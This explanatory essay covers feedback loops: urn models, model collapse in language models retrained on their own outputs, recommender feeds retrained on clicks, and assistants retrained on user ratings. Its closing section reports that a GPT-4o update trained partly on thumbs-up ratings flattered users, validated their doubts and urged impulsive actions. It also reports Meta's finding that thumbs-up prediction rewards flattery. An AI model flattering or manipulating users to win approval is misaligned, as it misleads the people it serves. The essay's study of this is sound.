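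Outside balls are more effective when the urn itself favours neither colour. If a standard urn also receives a steady supply of outside balls, a share *m* of them red, the push on the red share *x* becomes proportional to *m* − *x*. The red share then ends at *m* in every run, regardless of the early draws. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the outside balls represent. In Ensign and colleagues' model of predictive policing they represent reported crimes, and the paper acknowledges considerable evidence that crime reporting is noisy and skewed by area.

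### How long it takes

The result that all patrols end up in the second neighbourhood holds only in the limit of infinitely many patrols. Before that, each neighbourhood's records grow in proportion to their own size, with growth rates in the ratio 10 to 11. A theorem in Pemantle's survey then implies that the minority count grows as the majority count to the power 10/11, or about 0.91, so the ratio of majority to minority grows only as the majority count to the power 1/11.

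A police department that kept all its records would never see anything like the takeover that the theorem predicts, because the shift is too slow. If each neighbourhood starts with 100 records, the second has about 55% of the total after its count has grown tenfold, and about 65% after it has grown a thousandfold. To reach odds of 10 to 1, its count must grow by a factor of 10¹¹, to ten trillion records, which would take hundreds of billions of years to collect at one patrol a day.

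Now suppose the department replaces its records each round and sends patrols according to the latest batch alone. If the batches are large enough for luck to average out, each round multiplies the odds by 11/10. The odds then reach 10 to 1 after about 24 rounds, because 1.1²⁴ is about 9.8. A third department keeps all its records but collects enough new ones to double the total every round. Its odds rise by about 5% per round and reach 10 to 1 in just under 50 rounds.

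All three departments have the same crime rates and the same limit. They differ in how much of the training data is new at each round, which can matter far more in a retraining loop than the size of the advantage.

Stable mixed shares also differ in how quickly the urn approaches them. In the Oakland urn with reports, a 1% increase in the number of balls removes about 0.68% of the remaining gap, so the gap halves whenever the urn grows 2.8-fold. Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski (1987), in *Limit Theorems for Proportions of Balls in a Generalized Urn Scheme*, find that when a 1% increase removes more than 0.5% of the gap, the remaining fluctuations around the limit follow a bell curve whose width shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of draws. Below 0.5%, Pemantle explains, imbalances from the early draws outlast the noise from later ones.

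The urn that adds 1,000 balls of one colour and one of the other is an extreme case. When it grows by 1%, the imbalance shrinks by about 0.002%, so the urn has to grow by a factor of roughly 10¹⁵⁰ to halve the imbalance. Each colour's share does converge to 50%, but so slowly that anyone watching would conclude that the urn had locked in.

The table compares the variants. Unless otherwise noted, data accumulates and growth refers to the whole urn rather than a single colour.

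| Variant | Limit | Speed | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard urn | Random, and different in each run | Half of the final variance is present once the urn has doubled | Drift, then lock-in |
| Additions in the ratio 10 to 11 | 100% for the colour with larger additions | 10 to 1 from an even start takes 10¹¹-fold growth of the majority | Amplification if that colour leads; otherwise its rival's lead shrinks first |
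| The same ratio, with large batches that replace each other | The same | 10 to 1 from an even start takes about 24 rounds | The same, with more drift |
| 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other | 50% | Halving the imbalance takes about 10¹⁵⁰-fold growth | Lock-in for all practical purposes, though not in the limit |
| Chance proportional to the squared count | 0 or 100% | 60/40 becomes 10 to 1 after twelvefold growth | Amplification of a clear lead, ending in fixation; from an even start, luck picks the winner |
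| Majority of three, copied 90% of the time | About 15% or 85% | 60% becomes 80% after almost 5,000-fold growth | Amplification up to a ceiling, with lock-in |
| Equal additions, half of all new balls from outside | The outside mix | Fourfold growth halves the gap | Early drift wears off |
| Oakland rates, half the weight on reports | 60%, against a true 56.7% | 2.8-fold growth halves the gap | No lock-in; a lasting exaggeration of the real difference |

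## Models retrained on their own outputs

A retraining loop closely resembles an urn process when users don't influence which answers enter the log. The type of urn it resembles depends on whether the developer keeps the old data.

Suppose the assistant keeps getting the same question, and 10% of its original training answers express a minority view. Each answer is a ball in an urn, and the ball's colour represents the view expressed. If the developer adds each batch of the assistant's answers to the existing data, the urn gains balls and never loses any, so the loop is a Pólya urn filled in batches. If the developer replaces the old data with each new batch, the urn stays the same size. For an urn of 100 balls, each round consists of drawing a ball, recording its colour and putting it back 100 times, then replacing all the balls with 100 new ones in the recorded colours.

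Geneticists have studied this constant-size urn for about a century as the Wright–Fisher process. The balls stand for copies of a gene and the colours for its variants, and each generation inherits a random sample of the previous generation's genes. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) applies the comparison to language models, with words in place of gene variants, and interprets earlier findings of shrinking diversity as variants taking over by chance. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves that the match is exact for the simplest kind of language model, which stores only how often each word occurs.

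### A 10% view when new data replaces old

With 100 answers per round, the next batch contains the minority view 10 times on average, so its expected share stays at 10% in every later round. But if a batch happens to contain it 13 times, the next version expresses it 13% of the time, and the share has no tendency to return to 10%.

One measure of the remaining variety is how often two random picks from the batch disagree, if the first answer is put back before the second pick. At the start they disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). In any later batch of 100, there is a 1% chance of picking the same answer twice, and then the picks can't disagree. Each round therefore removes 1% of the disagreement on average, leaving about 37% of the initial disagreement after 100 rounds (0.99¹⁰⁰).

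The view's average share stays at 10%, but most runs end within 100 rounds. By a standard approximation from population genetics, after 100 rounds the view has vanished in about 78% of runs, has taken over completely in about 2%, and still coexists with its rival in the other 20%. Every run eventually ends at 0 or 100%. Because the average must still be 10%, the view takes over in 10% of runs and vanishes in 90%. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, give the general rule that a view's chance of disappearing is one minus its starting share.

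A majority view that starts at 90% gains 10 points in nine runs out of ten and loses 90 points in the tenth, so its average change is zero. Someone who watched a single assistant would probably see the view rise to 100%, and could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the loop favours majorities.

Replacing only part of the data delays this outcome but doesn't change it. In Riis's model, fresh output replaces a fraction *α* of the corpus each round, and the variance of one round's change is *α*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*M*, where *p* is the view's share and *M* is the size of the new batch. If a developer keeps a corpus of 1,000 answers and replaces 100 of them each round, the variance per round is a tenth of what it would be if the developer replaced all 1,000. But it then takes ten rounds to write 1,000 new answers, so the variance per new answer is the same.

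Larger batches slow the drift too. Ott (2026), in *Context Collapse*, proves for two simple statistical models that collapse occurs unless the data grows fast enough or the developer retains it. Xu and colleagues find that for unbiased learners, growth must be faster than linear. For the 10% view, if batches start at 100 answers and double each round, about 98% of the disagreement is never lost, but the thirtieth batch would need over 50 billion answers. Batches of 100, 200, 300 and so on grow too slowly to meet the threshold, but the disagreement would still take about 10³⁰ rounds to halve, so the threshold matters much more in theory than in practice.

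### Rare views go first

A view with share *p* is missing from a batch of *M* answers with probability (1 − *p*)^*M*. For a batch of 100 answers, that probability is about 1 in 40,000 for a 10% view and 37% for a 1% view. Under pure replacement, a view that is missing from one batch is lost permanently.

Suppose the original 100 answers express 100 different views. About 63 of them remain after the first round, about 16 after the tenth, and two or three after the hundredth. The number of surviving views falls predictably, but nobody can predict which ones will survive, because each has the same chance and its expected share is still 1%. A bias statistic that measures how concentrated the answers are therefore rises on average, while one that measures the share of a particular view drifts with no expected direction.

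What protects a view is the number of times it occurs, not its percentage. Suresh and colleagues prove that something which occurs *c* times in the original data is still present after *k* rounds with probability at least 1 − exp(−*c*/*k*). They also give a sharper version, which produces these figures for a corpus of a million words that the developer replaces in full each round:

| Occurrences in the original data | Chance of surviving 100 rounds |
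|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 100 | 86% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% |

The time it takes to forget a word is therefore roughly proportional to how often it occurred. Suresh and colleagues tested the theory on simple language models trained on Wikipedia text, generating a million words or word pieces per generation. Their formula for single words also fitted models that used several preceding words. They conclude that forgetting takes a long time, at least in such simple models. An earlier paper, *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024), covers "total collapse", in which only one word remains. With a million words per generation, that takes on the order of a million generations. The corpus would have lost most of its rare words long before then.

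Rare phrases have an extra disadvantage in models that use context. Riis retrained a model on its own imitations of Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction. The model predicted each word from the two before it, or from a shorter context if it had never seen that pair. As rare word pairs disappeared, it used the shorter context more often and its prose became more generic. Riis concludes that common forms have a compounding advantage over rare ones, so even this simple model departs slightly from neutral drift.

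### The same view when data accumulates

Suppose instead that the developer starts with 1,000 human answers, adds 1,000 generated ones each round and never discards any. The share in each new batch misses its expected value by chance, with a variance of 0.1 × 0.9/1,000 = 0.00009. The first generated batch is half of the pool, so only half of its error reaches the pool's share. The next batch is a third of the pool, and so on. The variance added over all future rounds is therefore

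0.00009 × (1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …).

The sum in brackets is π²/6 − 1, or about 0.645, so even after infinitely many rounds the standard deviation of the share is only about 0.76 percentage points. The next table compares the two workflows, each starting with one batch of human answers. The expected share is 10% throughout.

| Standard deviation of the view's share (points) | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | In the limit |
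|---|---|---|---|
| Replace, 100 answers a round | 9.3 | 24 | 30 |
| Replace, 1,000 answers a round | 3.0 | 9.3 | 30 |
| Accumulate, 100 answers a round | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Accumulate, 1,000 answers a round | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

A standard deviation of 30 points means every run has ended at 0 or 100%. Larger batches only postpone this if each batch replaces the earlier data, but they permanently reduce the spread between runs if the data accumulates.

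The human answers are a sample from a wider population, and their share differs from the population's with a variance of 0.00009. The loop adds 0.645 times that variance, so the total is π²/6 (about 1.645) times the error of a model trained once on human data. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, prove that the same factor limits the growth in test error for a large family of statistical models, no matter how many generations follow.

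Kazdan and colleagues derive a similar result for a quantity that varies continuously, such as the length of an answer, if its values follow a bell curve. With *n* samples a round under accumulation, the expected variance ends at

sin(π/√*n*) / (π/√*n*)

times its original value. That is 98% for 100 samples a round and 84% for only ten. Under replacement, the variance goes to zero in both cases.

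They tested real language models by repeatedly fine-tuning three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 on about 12,500 answers a round. As Gerstgrasser and colleagues had also found, the models' error on human text kept rising only when each round's answers replaced the earlier training data.

Kazdan and colleagues also tested a compromise in which the developer keeps all the data but trains each version on a random sample of fixed size. This is more realistic for a company whose computing budget doesn't grow with its archive. The error was higher than under full accumulation, but it still usually levelled off. For the 10% view with samples of 1,000, the calculated final standard deviation of the pool's share is about 0.92 points, compared with 0.76 under full accumulation. Each version's share also varies around the pool's by about another point, because the version is trained on only a sample.

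These experiments measured average error over all the test text. A model could completely lose a view that appears in one answer in a thousand with little effect on that average. So the results show that accumulation keeps a model usable, but the evidence that it preserves a particular rare view comes from the urn.

### What fresh data does to the drift

*A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (Borkar, 2025) covers almost any set of possible outputs, which matters because an assistant can give far more than two kinds of answer. In each round, the developer collects *N* samples, each drawn from an outside source, such as people, with probability *a* and otherwise from the current model. The new samples then replace the old ones.

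Under one of Borkar's two theorems, if a loop has no fresh data (*a* = 0), the model's distribution converges to a single answer, and chance determines which. In the proof, each answer's share is a martingale bounded between 0 and 1, so it must converge. Resampling keeps changing the shares while more than one answer remains, so they can converge only to a state with a single answer. If the model simply copies the frequencies in a fixed number of samples, it reaches that state after finitely many rounds.

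The other theorem says that if *a* is greater than zero, however small, the distribution's long-run average equals the outside source. If *m* is the long-run average share of a view and *s* its share in the source, then *m* must satisfy

*m* = *as* + (1 − *a*)*m*,

and the only solution is *m* = *s*. Every round closes a fraction *a* of any gap between the average and the source. Fixation is no longer permanent, because a lost view can come back with the next fresh sample that contains it.

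But the theorem concerns the average, and Borkar stresses that the samples are noisier than samples taken only from the source. For two views, the long-run variance of the share in a batch works out as

*s*(1 − *s*)/*N* ÷ [1 − (1 − *a*)²(1 − 1/*N*)].

With 100 answers a round and a 10% view in the source, this gives:

| Fresh share of each batch | Long-run average | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
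| 100% | 10% | 3.0 |
| 50% | 10% | 3.5 |
| 10% | 10% | 6.7 |
| 1% | 10% | 17 |
| None | 10% | 30 |

At 1%, a fresh answer expressing the minority view arrives about once every ten rounds. The view will often be absent for long stretches and occasionally dominate. A developer who calculated only the long-run average would miss these swings.

The table also suggests that if a developer gradually phases out the human data, the variance will approach its maximum as the fresh share approaches zero. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* (2026) proves for bell curves that gradually reducing the fraction of real data fails in the long run. With the same total amount of real data, keeping the fraction constant always works better.

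Generated text can still be useful because it carries information from earlier fresh batches. Suppose each round has 1,000 fresh answers and 1,000 generated ones. If a model trains on the fresh answers alone, its error relative to the source's 10% has a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points. Training on both sets with equal weight lowers this to 0.77. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) finds that the best weight for the real data is related to the golden ratio. Here, giving the fresh answers a weight of about 62% lowers the standard deviation to 0.75. This small gain only reduces noise, since the average stays at 10% whatever the weight.

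Kazdan and colleagues found a similar trade-off with Gemma 2. When they had 1,024 or fewer human examples, adding roughly a thousand generated ones lowered the error. With more human data, generated examples almost always made the model worse.

### When the fresh data is biased

A company may also add fresh data while keeping all the old data. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, prove that a model retrained this way converges to the source under fairly mild conditions. After *t* rounds, the error is roughly proportional to *t*^(−*α*) or *t*^(−*p*), whichever shrinks more slowly. Here *α* is the fresh share of each new batch, and *p* describes how quickly the model would improve if trained on clean data.

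The *α* part matches the urn that receives balls from outside. When half of the new balls come from outside, the pool must grow fourfold to halve its gap to the source, and when only a tenth do, it must grow 1,024-fold.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a small GPT-type language model (125 million parameters) for 50 rounds. With no fresh data, the variety of word sequences fell nearly to zero. With 10% fresh Wikipedia text in each round, variety held up and the model kept getting better at predicting unseen text. They used continual training, so older data affected later rounds only through the model's weights.

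All this assumes that the fresh data represents the population the developer cares about. If it comes from a fixed biased source, Wang and colleagues prove that the model converges to that source instead, at the same rate. Suppose the fresh answers come from a forum where 20% of people hold the minority view, compared with 10% of the wider population. If the developer replaces the data each round and a tenth of every batch is fresh, the expected minority share rises from 10% to about 15% in seven rounds. If the developer keeps the old data and adds batches with the same mix, the expected share reaches 12% when the pool has grown tenfold and 15% only when it has grown about a thousandfold.

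The generated answers slow the rise in the share. If the developer trained only on the newest forum answers, the share would jump to 20% in a single round. An auditor would see a steady rise in one direction and might well mistakenly blame it on the model training on its own outputs.

The same inertia also slows correction. Wang and colleagues show that a loop can recover from a biased start if the fresh data improves over time. But the error can't shrink faster than the bias in the incoming data, and it shrinks even more slowly when only a small share of the data is fresh. If data accumulates and a tenth of each new batch is fresh, a developer who completely fixes data collection today will still have half of the old bias when the pool is 1,024 times its current size.

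Outside data can also do harm when the developer uses it only as a filter. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, consider organisations such as hospitals, which cannot pool their records and may check generated data against their own small, unrepresentative sets. In their model, the developer keeps only the generated samples closest to this local reference set. The average then moves to the reference and the variety shrinks to zero, even though all the selected data accumulates. In simulations with 200 selected samples a round, the variety fell quickly and then more slowly. Accumulation prevents the collapse that neutral drift causes through random sampling, but it does not prevent this one, because the filter consistently favours one kind of output.

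### Drift depends on an unbiased learner

For a loop without selection or outside data, the mathematics predicts that the shares drift and that rare views usually disappear if the developer keeps replacing the data. The majority view is the most likely to displace the others, but only because it starts with more copies, and its expected share never rises. As with the standard urn, this doesn't support the original argument's prediction of growing bias.

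This prediction depends on the learner reproducing its training data without systematic error. Random errors are allowed, because they cause the drift. Borkar assumes that the model fits the samples exactly, and acknowledges that errors in the fit would certainly matter. In Riis's basic model, each new text is drawn directly from the frequencies in the old one.

Even a small systematic error in reproducing the training data changes the result. Suppose each version expresses the minority view 5% less often than its training data does, so that 10% becomes 9.5%. Under replacement, the expected share halves in about 14 rounds. Larger batches reduce random drift but not this systematic loss. With 100,000 answers a round, drift over those 14 rounds would be about a third of a percentage point, while the systematic loss would be five points. Accumulation slows the loss much more, since the pool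 would have to grow about a millionfold before the expected share halved.

The proofs that accumulation is safe also depend on assumptions about the learner. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, show that standard statistical conditions are enough to prevent collapse even as the fraction of real data approaches zero. They also construct learners that violate some of those conditions and collapse arbitrarily quickly, even though the original data is still in the training set.

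Real language models can fail the condition by a wide margin. Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, had eight small open models write a shared pool of 2,100 texts and retrained each model from its original weights on that pool. Over five generations, common words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand. A second run with different random seeds moved in almost exactly the same direction, whereas neutral drift should have taken it in a different one. When human text filled half of the pool, the models still followed the same path, but after five generations they were about 1.7 generations behind a comparable group without human text.

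## Feeds retrained on the clicks they collected

Unlike a model trained only on its own text, a recommendation feed learns from users' clicks. Users can click only the items the feed shows them, and each click raises that item's chance of being shown again. This makes a feed the closest real system to a Pólya urn, with items as colours and clicks as balls.

The chance that the next user clicks an item is a product:

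chance of a click = exposure × appeal.

Exposure is the chance that a user looks at an item, and appeal is the chance that someone who looks at it clicks. If a feed gives items exposure in proportion to their past clicks, and all items are equally appealing, the feed is a standard urn and the final shares are random. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) proves this for two equally good products. If one item is more appealing, the feed behaves like the urn with unequal additions, and that item's share of clicks slowly approaches 100%.

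Real feeds usually rank their items instead, and the top places get most of the attention.

### What ranking does to the urn

Suppose a feed ranks two equally appealing items by past clicks, and the top one gets 90% of the exposure. The leading item then has a 90% chance of getting the next click, whether it has 51% of past clicks or 60%. The urn function is therefore a step function, equal to 10% when an item's share of past clicks is below half and 90% when it is above half.

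The leader's share therefore moves towards 90%. A leader that starts with 600 clicks against 400 has, on average, 75% of all clicks when the total reaches 2,000 and 87% when it reaches 10,000. Ranking increases the leader's share up to a limit that depends on how much attention the top place gets.

The same feed also produces lock-in, because the first click usually decides the winner when both items start without clicks. Once one item is a click ahead, the other has a 1 in 9 chance of ever drawing level. If it does, both are again equally likely to win, so the item with the first click ends up ahead in 17 out of 18 runs.

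In *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes*, Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic (2019) prove that if users look more often at higher-ranked items, the order eventually stops changing, however many items there are. The final order need not match the items' appeal, but each item must collect clicks faster than the one below it. In the two-item feed, a worse item can keep the top place unless its rival is at least nine times as appealing. If it has half its rival's appeal and both start without clicks, the worse item ends up on top in about 29% of runs, and then gets 82% of new clicks.

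A lead can grow even when attention is less uneven than this. *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)* (2018) uses a model in which the strength of users' preference for highly ranked websites can vary. When that preference exceeds a threshold, the ratio between two sites' expected clicks keeps growing, and the initial ranking determines which site benefits. The outcome also depends on the ranking rule. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* proves that the best product ends up with the whole market if the market ranks products by quality instead of popularity.

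Ranking can also magnify a difference between groups of users. Suppose 80% of users click only on X items, 20% click only on Y items, and everyone gets the same ranking with X on top. X then gets a click on up to 72% of visits (0.8 × 0.9) and Y on up to 2% (0.2 × 0.1). Y gets less than 3% of the logged clicks, although 20% of users prefer it. Personalised feeds weaken this effect but still pool data across users. In the simulations in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), popularity bias grew as recommendations fed back into the data, generally with a stronger effect on minority-group users.

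### Parallel worlds in the Music Lab

A platform has only one history, which makes it hard to tell how much of an item's success was luck. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) solved this by creating several histories. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants, who could listen to songs, rate them and download them. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight separate "worlds", each starting with zero downloads, where they could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song.

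They ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each participant. In the second, each world listed them in a column with the most downloaded song on top.

Both times, downloads were more unequal in each of the eight worlds than among participants who saw no counts. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the group that saw no counts. Both effects were larger when the songs were ranked, as the two-item example would suggest, although the change in layout from a grid to a column may have contributed.

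The differences between worlds are strong evidence of chance, since the worlds had the same songs and the same kind of participants. The rise in inequality is weaker evidence of amplification, since a standard urn that starts nearly empty also becomes lopsided. Salganik and colleagues provided better evidence of amplification by fitting curves to the results of all eight worlds. The curves suggest that the songs people liked best without seeing counts gained more than their proportional share of downloads, especially in the ranked version. So the experiment gives evidence of both lock-in and amplification, though it was too short to show whether the shares had settled permanently.

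Quality limited the effect. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. *Leading the Herd astray* tested this limit more severely by showing 12,207 participants inverted popularity figures, so that unpopular songs looked like hits. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the inversion did not last across the market as a whole. Franchini also mentions experiments in which a less appealing option lost an artificial early lead. An urn with a ranking rule allows for both results, because a false lead lasts only if the extra exposure outweighs the difference in appeal.

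### Recommenders that retrain

Music Lab counted downloads but trained no model. Simulations add the training step, and two early ones came from Chaney and colleagues (2018) and Jiang and colleagues (2019). According to *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), small initial biases in this work grew into large imbalances, and users came to see a narrower range of items.

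Barlacchi and colleagues ran a simulation with real purchase histories from 1,021 Amazon customers and listening histories from 366 users of the music site Last.fm. They tested eight recommenders, retrained each one monthly for two simulated years, and varied how often users followed the recommendations. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all items are chosen equally often and close to 1 if a few items account for nearly all choices.

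With the Amazon data, concentration generally rose as users relied more on recommendations. For the SpectralCF recommender, the final coefficient was 0.71 when users ignored the recommendations and 0.95 when they always followed them. Coffee, the most popular item, sold 36% more when users followed SpectralCF 80% of the time than when they followed it 20% of the time, while sales of electrical outlets fell by 86%. The effect was much weaker with the Last.fm data, where a simpler recommender based on similar items sent listeners towards less popular artists.

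In both datasets, concentration grew more slowly over time. That fits an urn model in which concentration has a ceiling better than one in which the leader takes everything.

Each simulated user's choices also narrowed over time, but this happened no matter how often users followed the recommendations, so the recommender cannot be the whole explanation. When these users choose for themselves, 80% of the items they consider are either popular overall or ones they have often chosen before, so the simulation has a rich-get-richer process even without a recommender.

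### A small push to a real feed

A platform can test for the loop directly by changing what it shows to randomly chosen users and then tracking their feeds after the change ends. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed a 2022 experiment of this kind on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. The boost ended for each user once one such video had appeared. In a sample of 200,000 users, 18% of the treatment group saw one of these videos, compared with 2% of the control group.

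The reminders backfired, and late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group than in the control group during the campaign week. Over the next eight weeks, games made up a 3.9% larger share of the treatment group's feed than of the control group's, and books made up a 2.4% smaller share. Luo and colleagues argue that the platform had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity content and rarely showed them any, so it collected too few reactions to correct the mistake until the campaign forced it to show them more.

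They infer the algorithm's response from the changed feeds. Treated users also watched a larger fraction of what the feed offered in almost every category, so a change in their habits may explain part of the result.

The effect on late-night use shrank to 3.6% by the eighth week, and the effect on total use disappeared after the sixth. Celebrity entertainment kept less than half of its initial gain in feed share. A standard urn would have kept the gain on average, so the feed looked more like an urn in which old balls lose weight. It showed no sign of lock-in.

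That evidence may understate the loop's strength, because the platform treated only 10% of its users. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) explains that the algorithm serving most of the traffic shapes user behaviour and future training data for everyone. A test on a small group can therefore miss part of the effect the change would have if it applied to all users.

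### Exploration, novelty and ageing

Platforms can explore by giving some places to items that would otherwise rank too low to get them. In the two-item feed, suppose the platform splits a fraction of all exposure evenly at random, and still splits the rest 90/10 in favor of the item with more clicks. The table gives the leader's long-run share of clicks.

| Exposure assigned at random | Leader's share if both items are equally appealing | Leader's share if it has half its rival's appeal |
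|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 82% |
| 20% | 82% | 69% |
| 50% | 70% | 54% |
| 60% | 66% | It loses the lead |

Random exploration lowers the ceiling, but a modest amount does not end lock-in. Because the feed still ranks by total clicks, it must assign more than 58% of exposure at random before an item with twice the appeal of its rival is certain to overtake it. If the feed ranked by clicks per showing, far fewer random showings would reveal the better item. *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (2025) proposes more structured exploration, which needs only two steps to compare creators.

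Users may also tire of seeing the same thing. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Timee, a Japanese platform for one-off shifts. Workers there save job listings and get a notification when an employer posts a shift. A recommender that only predicts which listings workers will save concentrates exposure on popular listings, many of which offer few shifts. The researchers built one that directs exposure to listings with unfilled shifts. Timee used it in Aomori prefecture for a month in early 2026 and kept the old recommender in Iwate.

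Fewer listings in Aomori went almost unseen, and more workers found shifts. Workers were also more likely to save a listing they saw, apparently because the new system repeated itself less. In an urn, this would mean a colour's appeal falls as the same people keep drawing it, which flattens the urn function and weakens the leader's advantage. The evidence is limited because an unrelated change in either prefecture could have affected the comparison.

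News, job offers and videos also lose appeal as they age. In the two-item feed, an old leader can keep the top place until its appeal falls below a ninth of its rival's, so fading appeal alone may not remove it. A feed that favours recent uploads replaces it much sooner. In the urn, this corresponds to removing every ball of the old item's colour, so no single item can stay locked in for long. A group of items can still stay locked in if new uploads inherit an advantage from their creator's followers or from the model's estimate for their category.

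### AI-generated items in the catalogue

AI-generated posts and videos now compete with human-made ones in the same feeds. According to *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), Facebook's vice president of product, Jagjit Chawla, has said the platform treats them like human-made content. If users like and share them, the feed shows more of them. So whether the loop favours AI items depends largely on their appeal to users.

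Some evidence suggests that a feed ranked by engagement would favour AI-generated items. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) reports field tests of advertisements in which versions refined with AI clustered among the best performers, so such a feed would promote them. But a predictive model had helped select those versions, so they are not representative of AI output in general. A review, *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), cites a study in which the feedback loop amplified recommenders' bias towards AI-generated items.

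*Scale over Preference* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the largest production study, suggests the opposite. It examined a channel on a Chinese video platform with over 400 million daily users, where AI videos made up about 30% of uploads. It compared 178,854 pairs of AI and human-made videos, matched on factors such as creator and category. The AI videos were typically shown 59 fewer times in their first month, and reached 90% of their exposure for that month two days sooner. Users were also 7.6 percentage points less likely to watch an AI video beyond the platform's minimum time. When the supply of AI videos rose, new ones typically got less exposure.

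AI creators nevertheless got about as many total views as comparable human creators, because they uploaded more. In urn terms, AI balls were arriving from outside. Their share of the urn can rise even while the feed gives each AI item less exposure than a human-made one. The design of the feed also mattered: AI videos got less exposure from an algorithm driven by all users' reactions than from one driven by each user's own. (The study covers one channel, and some of its authors work for the video company Kuaishou.)

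A rising share of AI content is therefore poor evidence that a ranking algorithm favours it, and so is the popularity of channels that use it. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) reports that four of the ten YouTube channels with the most subscribers in May 2025 used AI-generated material in every video, but some of these channels showed signs of artificially inflated growth.

Human creators may respond by producing less. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a platform for anime and manga art, before and after the launch of a prominent AI image generator. Illustrators who did not adopt AI as a main tool got fewer bookmarks and uploaded less. Uploads fell more among those who drew characters from series that attracted more AI images.

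A low share of exposure can turn into fixation if creators leave. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) gives an example with three creators. Showing each user the most suitable work gives the first creator 95% of the exposure, the second 5% and the third none. Creators with much less than 10% are likely to leave, including the second, whose work some users like best. Later clicks cannot bring back work that is no longer in the catalogue. Guaranteeing every creator minimum exposure would keep the second, but the feed would also have to show the third, whose work has little value for any user.

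## Assistants retrained on the answers users prefer

When a company retrains an assistant on users' reactions, the next version writes different answers, whereas clicks on a feed only change which existing items it shows. Through retraining, any kind of answer that users tend to prefer can become more common, whether or not the company wanted it to.

### How reactions enter training

A company can log whether an assistant's users give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which of two answers they choose, whether they continue the conversation, and whether they come back the next day. Companies say little about what they do with these logs, but Meta and OpenAI have each described a case in some detail.

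*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta built 15 successive versions of a chatbot that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted to increase engagement, and used week-long tests on randomly chosen users to measure its breadth (how regularly people engaged during the week) and depth (how much they engaged if they did so at all). Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024 did better than the version before. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

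Meta could not train directly on these figures because they describe groups of users, not single answers. Instead, it trained reward models, which score each answer. The most important one was trained on the choices of paid annotators, who picked the more engaging answer in each pair. Others predicted what real users would do. Meta tried five such signals and kept two: whether the user would reply within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up.

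These two predictions helped to select training data. For each logged conversation, a model wrote several candidate answers, and the highest-scoring one entered the training set if its score was high enough. This is curation, but with a model of the users making the selection. Meta restarted each version from the same Llama 3.1 model and mixed in some of that model's original training data, which acts as reference data.

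OpenAI used ratings more directly. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company scores an assistant's answers with a set of reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users, then trains the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. An update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which reached all users on 25 April 2025, added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

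The ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had no pre-release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

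Meta's experience suggests how ratings could have this effect. Nie and colleagues found that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up learns to favour flattery. Users rarely give one to an early clarifying question, so the model also learns to prefer long answers. Meta therefore kept the model's predictions out of its reinforcement learning and used them only to select data.

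| Reaction | Meta's character chatbot | OpenAI's GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Predicted thumbs-up helps select training answers | A reward signal in training |
| Choices between answers | Paid annotators' choices train the main reward model | Part of the tests before release |
| Continuing the conversation | Predicted replies help select training answers | General usage patterns are part of the tests before release |
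| Return visits | Part of the tests that compare versions and training methods | The same |

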